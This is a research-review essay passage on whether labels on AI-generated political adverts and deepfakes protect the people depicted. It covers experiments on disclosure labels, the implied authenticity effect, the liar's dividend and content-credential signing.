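About 30 American states now have laws on AI in political adverts, and courts have blocked two of them on free-speech grounds, according to Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*. The laws haven't produced much disclosure. By early October, many of the AI-generated adverts that Franz and Ridout (2026) had found this year didn't disclose the use of AI, according to their report *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Adverts that use AI to attack a rival are not uncommon, and some are more obviously fake than others, Goldin (2026) found in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* for the Associated Press.

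In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the effect of labelling such adverts. Brennen described the experiment in a Marketplace interview, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About a thousand participants watched two adverts for invented candidates in invented races for county commission, a local governing body, set in real districts. Some candidates were Republicans, some were Democrats, and others had no clear party.

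The adverts carried one of two labels or none. One label followed Michigan's law, which applies only to deceptive uses of AI, and described the video as "manipulated by technical means" and depicting "speech or conduct that did not occur". The other followed Florida's law, which covers all uses, and described the video as "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the advert's accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

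Labels made participants rate the candidate who had used AI as less appealing and less trustworthy. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small". They appeared when the candidate belonged to the participant's own party or to none, but not to the opposing party. Participants already rated opponents so low that the ratings had little room to fall, and the same was probably true of how Pelosi's critics rated her.

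The result for attack adverts surprised Brennen most. Participants rated the attacker and the person attacked about equally when the advert had no label. Adding a label significantly lowered the attacker's ratings but didn't change those of the person attacked.

This is encouraging in one respect, because viewers evidently managed to hold the label against whoever ran the attack advert. If they simply thought worse of everyone connected with a labelled video, the person attacked should have lost ground too. We can't separate these explanations using an advert that promotes a candidate, because the person shown is also the person responsible.

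But Brennen didn't tell the interviewer whether the attack advert showed a fake of the opponent or only made claims about them. If it only made claims, the study is about accusations, and the opponent's situation is like that of Christian Whittaker, the politician whom a fake witness accused of a hit-and-run, rather than Eiswert's. The study is still the closest thing available to a test of whether a label moves blame from the target to the maker.

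### Why a penalty for the attacker doesn't clear the target

Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Brennen as telling the Washington Post that the candidate under attack "was actually rated more trustworthy, more appealing" than the one who made the advert. This ranking changed because the attacker's ratings fell, so it doesn't show that the label repaired the target's reputation.

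As a hypothetical example, suppose voters would rate two unknown candidates at 50 out of 100 if they saw no adverts. One candidate then runs an advert attacking the other. Without a label, both fall to 40, the target because of the accusation and the attacker because people dislike attack adverts. With a label, the attacker falls to 30 and the target still falls to 40. The target is now ahead, but still ten points lower than before the attack.

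We can't tell from Brennen's results whether the real numbers looked like this, because the study compared adverts with and without labels, and the interview mentions no group that rated the candidates without seeing an attack. The label may have failed to repair the harm to the target, or the attack may have done no harm. Researchers on retracted accusations solve this problem by including people who never hear the accusation, and studies of labels should do the same.

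The study might also have missed a small improvement for the target. It spread about a thousand people over several versions of the advert, and the effect on the attacker was small, so an even smaller effect on the target could well have gone undetected.

The change in ranking still helps a politician, because a candidate can win an election when the opponent does worse. Eiswert, the principal, wasn't competing with Darien, the athletic director. If every parent in Pikesville had come to despise Darien but none had thought better of Eiswert, Eiswert still couldn't have gone back to his school. Similarly, Green and Donahue's readers turned against a lying author but went on believing the story.

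A viewer might reasonably punish the attacker without changing their opinion of the target, because the label covers the whole advert. Florida's wording is equally true of a video that fakes an opponent's confession and one that reports the opponent's real voting record over an AI-generated picture of a courthouse. A viewer can therefore accept the label, dislike the campaign for using AI, and still think the accusation is probably right. Michigan's wording is less ambiguous because viewers learn from it that something in the video never happened, but they still have to guess what.

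Participants in the New York University study also knew whom to penalise, because they were rating both candidates and one of them had run the advert. Viewers of most deepfakes don't know who is responsible. An "AI-generated" label on the Pikesville clip would not have identified Darien, so parents would have had no obvious new target for any anger they stopped feeling towards the person impersonated.

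Even when people know who made a fake, they may barely penalize the maker. In a study of more than 7,600 Americans, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) found that people strongly objected to deceptive uses of AI in campaigns but hardly lowered their opinion of the parties responsible. A campaign that thinks a fake will hurt its opponent therefore has little reason to hold back, whether or not the fake is labeled.

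### What the political consultants found

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants has since run its own experiment. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, it used a mock advert in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. One version contained no AI, and the other had the same script but used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. The researchers showed each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and viewers recorded their reactions from moment to moment.

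Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the notice appeared, even when the advert contained no AI, so viewers were reacting to the notice rather than anything odd about the picture. They also paid more attention after reading it, which made them more critical. Trust fell more among people less familiar with the technology.

The foundation has an interest in this result because its parent association represents the people who make political adverts, many of whom want fewer rules about them. Its director of advocacy, Julie Sweet, has presented the findings as a warning to lawmakers. *Campaigns & Elections* gives no sample size and no figures for how far trust fell. The podcast describes the work as the first empirical research on AI disclosures in political adverts, overlooking the New York University study, which the press reported in October 2024. Still, both studies found that a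 notice lowers trust in the advertiser, and the moment-by-moment method is a good way to show that the notice caused the drop.

The reported results cover the message and how much viewers trusted it, but not what they thought of the opponent. The AI version copied a candidate for the candidate's own advert, so it is closer to Jennifer Wexton's speech to Congress than to an impersonation.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) nevertheless applies the consultants' study to an impersonation. In June 2026 a pro-Trump group called Citizens for Sanity announced a large purchase of advertising time in Texas for a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" in praise of gender transitions for minors. The article suggests that such a video may make voters more sceptical of the claim about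 Talarico, and of later adverts that repeat it.

Brennen's experiment doesn't show that a label would help Talarico. Viewers trusted the advert less, but their opinion of the person it attacked didn't improve. Few viewers will think Talarico really recorded the song, so most don't need a label to know the video is fake. The people most likely to be moved by it are those who think it exaggerates something true, and a label about AI gives them no reason to change their minds.

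### Wording, size, colour and timing

A label can only work if people notice it. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that up to 37% of participants in the New York University study couldn't recall seeing any language about AI. Some of them may have remembered correctly, because Michigan's label doesn't mention AI. But Brennen thinks many viewers missed the labels, and told Jackson (2026), a reporter for Michigan Public, that research generally finds voters don't notice disclaimers in adverts.

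The size of a label makes a large difference. In the consultants' experiment, many viewers missed the notice in small type, while larger type measurably reduced their trust. A legislator who wants to inform viewers will therefore want larger type than a campaign that wants to persuade them. Two laws that require the same label wording can also have quite different effects if the type size differs.

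A label's wording also affects people who notice it. When Brennen's team asked which technologies had produced the advert, participants who had seen Michigan's label mostly chose technologies like video editing, as did those who had seen no label. Participants thought of AI only when the label mentioned it. So "manipulated" may convey deception but not the use of AI, whereas "AI-generated" doesn't convey deception. The combined labels in the December 2023 experiment, which lowered belief by 0.28 and 0.34 standard deviations, are a reasonable attempt to convey both.

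Labels help the person impersonated more by saying that content is deceptive than by saying that it was made with AI. A parent in Pikesville didn't need to know whether Darien had used a neural network, a sound editor or an actor. Brennen similarly told Jackson that rules should apply to deceptive content whatever technology someone used to make it. Yet participants in the 2024 study were least supportive of requiring labels only for deceptive uses, the approach most states had chosen. They preferred labels on every use of AI, perhaps because they didn't trust campaigns to decide which of their own adverts were deceptive.

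Two experiments in China used red labels, with different results. Lin and Zhang's red notice made false posts more credible. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, showed 317 social media users deepfake videos with warnings that varied in colour and in how concrete the wording was. Concrete warnings made people less likely to engage with the deepfake. They also made people more likely to say they would check it when the label was red, but not when it was white.

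These results are compatible. Lin and Zhang's notice was red, but its only concrete information was that something had detected AI, so readers who looked at it learned little about whether the post was true. A red label probably gets attention, and the wording determines what people do with it. For a deepfake, "AI has altered this man's voice" is more concrete than "this content may be misleading". No one has reported testing the two against each other, but Zheng's results suggest that the first would work better.

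*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Gamage and colleagues that found a label's position can change both whether people see it and what they take it to mean. The 2026 paper also notes that a label gives viewers a category for an item but no evidence about it. A viewer who reads "AI info" beside a video doesn't learn which part is artificial, how anyone knows, or whether the person in it objects.

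In the study of fake headlines by Grady and colleagues, a warning before the headline did no better after two weeks than a correction afterwards, even though people find it easier to discount a message when they know about its source in advance. The consultants' results suggest a different benefit of showing the label early, because viewers became more critical from the moment the notice appeared. If the notice came at the end of a one-minute clip, they would have a minute to listen uncritically.

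MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested four ways of labelling video adverts and found that none hurt the adverts' performance, although viewers became more aware that AI had made them, according to TV Technology's *Study*. People watching a shampoo advert aren't relying on it as evidence that something happened. This may explain both that result and the larger penalty in politics, where viewers are trying to work out whether to trust somebody.

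### Credentials, watermarks and consent

Nearly all of these experiments used a sentence or two of text. Content credentials contain much more information, and viewers might respond to them differently. Feng and colleagues tested something similar in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), with 595 people in the United States and Britain who looked at images in a social media feed. Information about an image's origins often made people doubt deceptive images, particularly when it showed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But participants tended to confuse whether the record was sound with whether the post was true.

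That confusion would matter for a deepfake. Suppose someone generates a clip of a headteacher with a tool that signs its output, and the credentials stay attached. Checking software correctly reports that the signature is valid, because the tool did make the file. A hurried viewer who sees "valid" beside the headteacher's face may conclude that the video is genuine. A good design would first show that AI made the clip, and leave the signature's status for people who look for it.

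None of the experiments above tested a notice that a detector had found a watermark. Such a notice would probably work much like an "AI-generated" label, though viewers might trust a detector a little more than a platform's unexplained judgment. However, Lin and Zhang's notice that AI had been "detected" didn't help their readers spot false posts.

Nor did any of them test a label about consent, such as "not authorised by the person shown". Viewers who see "AI-generated" still have to work out whether the person in the video used AI, as Wexton did, or is a victim of it. "Not authorised" would make that clear, and it implies that somebody else made the video and wronged the person in it. In Brennen's study, viewers who knew who was responsible directed their disapproval at the right person. Knowing at least who wasn't responsible might help in the same way.

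It might also fail because viewers could reasonably think a politician would say that about any embarrassing recording, as many readers did when Eiswert's union said the clip was a fake. The label also doesn't necessarily mean the words are false, as the dubbed interview showed. A label that read "she did not say this" would be clearer, but a platform would have to be very sure before using it.

A simple experiment could test whether labels change belief in a deepfake and blame for it. Researchers could make a damaging deepfake of a well-known person, with her agreement. Some participants would see it without a label, and others would see it labelled "AI-generated", "AI-generated without her permission" or "she did not say this". Another group would not see the clip, as a baseline for measuring the damage. All participants would say what they thought of her. Those who saw the clip would also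 say whether they believed the words were hers, and how responsible she and the clip's unknown maker each were for it.

Some researchers who study fakes already ask how viewers see the person depicted. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured how 802 people saw a politician after viewing different kinds of manipulated video, because they thought earlier work had relied too much on whether viewers found a video credible. Researchers who study labels still mostly ask about the post. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, surveyed 2,373 Americans about how much influence they thought warning labels on AI disinformation had during the 2024 presidential election. That may predict whether people support labelling laws, but it doesn't show whether a label would restore anyone's good opinion of a candidate.

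## How labels affect genuine recordings and unlabelled fakes

Platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through ordinary searches. Labels don't help people impersonated in the rest, and may even hurt them, because viewers used to seeing "AI-generated" on fakes may assume that an unlabelled clip is real. A person caught on a genuine recording can also now claim that AI made it.

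### Posts without a label

The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to take unlabelled items as genuine because other items carry labels. The idea comes from fact-checking research. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made readers believe headlines without warnings slightly more, which they called the implied truth effect. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the possibility that labels on manipulated media would have a similar effect.

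*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested how labelling some fakes affects belief in genuine photographs and unlabelled fakes. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each saw 12 mock Instagram posts. Six showed genuine news photographs, and six showed pictures made or altered with AI, such as Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. A third of participants saw no labels. For the rest, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

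Each label lowered belief in the fakes that carried it by about 0.09. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (margin of error 0.006 to 0.031), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

Most of this rise came from the genuine photographs, which gained 0.024. The unlabelled fakes gained 0.011, which could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to show that the two gains differ. If this pattern is real, the effect is mostly welcome, because viewers were too sceptical of the genuine photographs to begin with. Those photographs averaged only about 0.63, and one of the Bavarian premier Markus Söder at McDonald's scored 0.58.

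The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and confident online. The paper describes the key comparison in two ways. In one, a participant counts as exposed after seeing any label in the survey. In the other, only pictures shown after the first label count, so the exposed ratings come later in the survey on average, which could account for a little of the small rise.

Other experiments differ on how much the effect matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, apparently because two effects cancelled out. Labels on some images implied that the others were authentic, but also made people more sceptical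 of images in general, much as a general warning about deepfakes does.

A false accusation can also come with a genuine picture, such as a real photograph of a headteacher beside an invented quotation. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. An accurate labelling system would not label such a post, because AI didn't make the picture.

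### A feed with a hundred fakes

Imagine a feed containing 100 fakes, each of a different person. The example uses these figures:

- Without any labels, viewers give each fake a belief score of 39 out of 100. The Tyson picture scored this when it had no label, and I assume that all the fakes are equally convincing.
- A label lowers the score by 9 points, as in the German experiment.
- Seeing labels on other posts raises the score of an unlabelled fake by 1.1 points. This is the German estimate, but the true figure may be zero, so treat it as an assumption.
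- The platform labels 33 of the 100. This is an assumption based on the audit.

Without labels, every fake has a belief score of 39. With labels, the score falls to 30 for 33 people's fakes and rises to 40.1 for the other 67. The average falls to 36.8, but two-thirds of the people impersonated are slightly worse off than they would be without labels.

On these assumptions, a person whose fake goes unlabelled is worse off, however many other fakes the platform labels, unless labels create at least as much extra scepticism as extra trust. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest they may.

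A person who doesn't yet know whether the platform will label the fake faces a likely small loss and a less likely larger gain. The two balance when the chance of a label is about 11% (1.1 divided by 10.1). If the gain for unlabelled fakes were 1.9 points, the average for all unlabelled pictures in the German experiment, the break-even chance would be about 17%.

| Chance that the fake gets a label (assumed) | Expected change in belief, compared with no labels anywhere |
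|---|---|
| 33% | −2.2 points |
| 11% | About 0 |
| 5% | +0.6 points |

The bottom row could describe someone whose enemy knows how to avoid labels, but 0.6 points is much smaller than the damage the fake itself does.

The example also assumes that the gain for unlabelled fakes stays the same whatever share the platform labels, which is probably wrong. Suppose a tenth of the realistic clips in a feed are fake, and viewers know what share of fakes the platform labels. With no labels, a viewer should think a clip has a 10% chance of being fake. If the platform labels a third of fakes, the chance for an unlabelled clip is 6.9%. If it labels 90%, the chance is 1.1%. Labelling more fakes therefore leaves fewer victims unprotected, but makes things worse for each of them because viewers have more reason to trust unlabelled clips.

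### Calling a genuine recording fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling a genuine recording a fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named it in 2019, though the tactic is older than deepfakes. The American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

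Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed opponents.

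When the scandal was in text, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. The gains came from supporters, independents and opponents. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, the share who thought the politician had really said the words fell from 44% to about 36%.

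Calling a video a deepfake didn't raise support for the politician in three of four tests. In the fourth, just after the 2022 midterm elections, blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss than text. They also note that the claims weren't quite equivalent, since in the video condition the politician had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, while in the text condition he only needed a denial.

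Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a large effect with video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

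On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the leadership ability of the politicians who lied at 4.39 and 4.07, and of those who apologised at 2.97 and 3.01. People who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, though for one politician they were undecided (4.12).

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Grohmann and colleagues compared lying with apologising, while Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared it with silence. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, so much of the rest may come from the harm that confessing does. Lying about a video probably works better than admitting to it, but there is little evidence that it works better than saying nothing.

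The difference may have other causes. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to dismiss. Their own participants didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them. The German study is also more recent, from early 2024, and people have had more reason to doubt video with each year.

A platform label could make a false claim that a genuine recording is fake more convincing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns about attacks that make authentic media look synthetic, and about provenance records that are accurate but misleading. For example, a politician's aide could run a damaging genuine clip through an AI tool that only sharpens the picture. The tool would correctly record its use of AI, and the platform might then label the clip. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment,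 a false deepfake warning removed about a third of a genuine confession's effect, even though no politician cited the warning.

### When the denial is true

Eiswert's union said that the Pikesville recording was fake, and Fouts said the same about his tapes. Only one of these claims was true, but a listener can't tell which from the claim alone.

The more often guilty people deny what they said, the less a denial should change a listener's mind. Suppose a parent thinks it 70% likely that a principal said the words in a clip, and that an innocent principal would certainly deny it. If a guilty one would deny it 80% of the time, a denial should lower the parent's estimate only to 65%. If a guilty one would always deny it, the estimate should stay at 70%. So when guilty people benefit from false denials, they make later denials by innocent people less convincing. Staying silent would still be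 worse for an innocent principal, since a parent would expect him to speak up.

The research on liars is therefore also the best available evidence about honest victims, and it isn't very encouraging. Participants had no way of knowing that the claims were false, so an honest politician using the same words would presumably have done no better. Schiff and colleagues write that people who need to rebut actual deepfakes "may find there is no truth-teller's dividend either". In their third experiment, mentioning misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than a simple denial did, a difference that could be due to chance.

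Supporting evidence makes much more difference. In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues asked 1,200 people to act as jurors in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe. The main evidence was a screenshot of the governor's messages. When the governor only said the messages were fake, two-thirds of jurors believed the screenshot showed wrongdoing, even though 70% of participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could. When the defence offered any supporting evidence, no more than 26% did. Letting jurors try a tool for forging screenshots worked better than testimony from expert cryptographers.

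The researchers acknowledge that a defence with no evidence looks especially suspicious in court, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The evidence was also generic. A forgery tool shows only that somebody could have faked the message, so it would help a guilty governor as much as an innocent one. It would presumably stop being persuasive once every defendant used it.

An honest victim needs evidence that a liar can't get, such as the forensic report in Pikesville or the original private conversation from which Darien cloned the voice, and it helps if somebody else presents it. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. This result is more hopeful than that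 of the experiment in which a fact-check failed to repair opinions of Pelosi.

Getting such evidence takes time, though. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* points out that dismissing something true now takes almost no effort, while checking it is slow and likely to get slower. Eiswert had to wait three months for the police, but a guilty politician may need people to doubt a clip only until the election.

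### Signing genuine recordings

One proposed remedy is for people to sign their genuine statements with content credentials, so that viewers become suspicious of anything unsigned. Leica released the first consumer camera to attach these credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Signing the denial itself does little, because a signature shows who issued a statement, not whether it is true. Nobody in Pikesville doubted that the union's statement came from the union. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the C2PA standard was never designed to determine authenticity and that its promoters have sometimes overstated what it can do. For example, a camera that signs its pictures would also sign a picture of a screen playing a deepfake.

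Signing genuine recordings is a more promising idea, and its value depends on how many of them still have a signature when they reach viewers. Assume that a viewer thinks a shocking clip has a 20% chance of being fake before checking for a signature, and that no fake ever carries a valid one. The table shows how likely the viewer should think the clip is to be fake after finding that it is unsigned.

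| Share of genuine recordings that reach viewers signed | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 96% |

At least three-quarters of genuine recordings would have to be signed for a missing signature to make this clip more likely fake than not. For a viewer to be 90% sure it was fake, about 97% would have to be signed.

We are very far from that, because signing is optional and most uploads strip the credentials. Even if cameras signed 95% of genuine recordings but uploads stripped half of those signatures, a viewer would think an unsigned clip had about a one in three chance of being fake.

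The share of genuine recordings that are signed also has to be measured among recordings of the same kind. A president's office could sign every official address, and viewers could learn to distrust an address without a signature. But the office would not sign a secret recording of the president insulting an ally, so a fake of one would look no more suspicious than before. The Pikesville clip seemed to be a private conversation. Even if Eiswert had signed every school announcement for ten years, parents could not have concluded anything from the missing signature on a recording of him talking in private.

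Private individuals gain less than public figures do from signing their public statements. Viewers can notice a missing signature only if they know that the person signs. Journalists might know this about a president, but hardly anybody would know it about a headteacher. Other people also make most of the recordings of a private person, on whatever phones they have. Dr Marquis is an exception because he can say that he makes no adverts, which works as well as signing every advert would, but only with people who have heard him say so.

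A private person would gain much more if phones signed all recordings automatically and platforms kept the signatures, since a real clip from a colleague's phone would then normally have one. But a colleague who secretly recorded the principal might well remove the signature to avoid being identified, so viewers couldn't treat a missing signature as proof that a clip was fake.

I have found no published experiment on whether an authenticated denial, or a habit of signing recordings, protects someone from a fake. The nearest evidence is about labels on genuine items. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, when Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels alongside the warnings, people no longer gave unmarked headlines extra belief. That would cancel the small advantage unlabelled fakes get when other items are labelled, which is a much weaker result than making people doubt the fakes.

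Signing can also reduce trust in genuine material. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, people trusted an item less when they saw that its provenance record was incomplete or invalid, and they sometimes disbelieved honest posts as a result. An ordinary editing program could damage a record in this way without anyone intending to deceive.

The ACLU of Florida worries that, once credentials are standard, software would flag anything without one as untrusted, including work made with small or homemade programs that no authority has approved. A witness who films a beating on an old phone would have the same problem. So would whoever taped Fouts, because a mayor who signed all his speeches could tell voters that the unsigned tapes must be fake.
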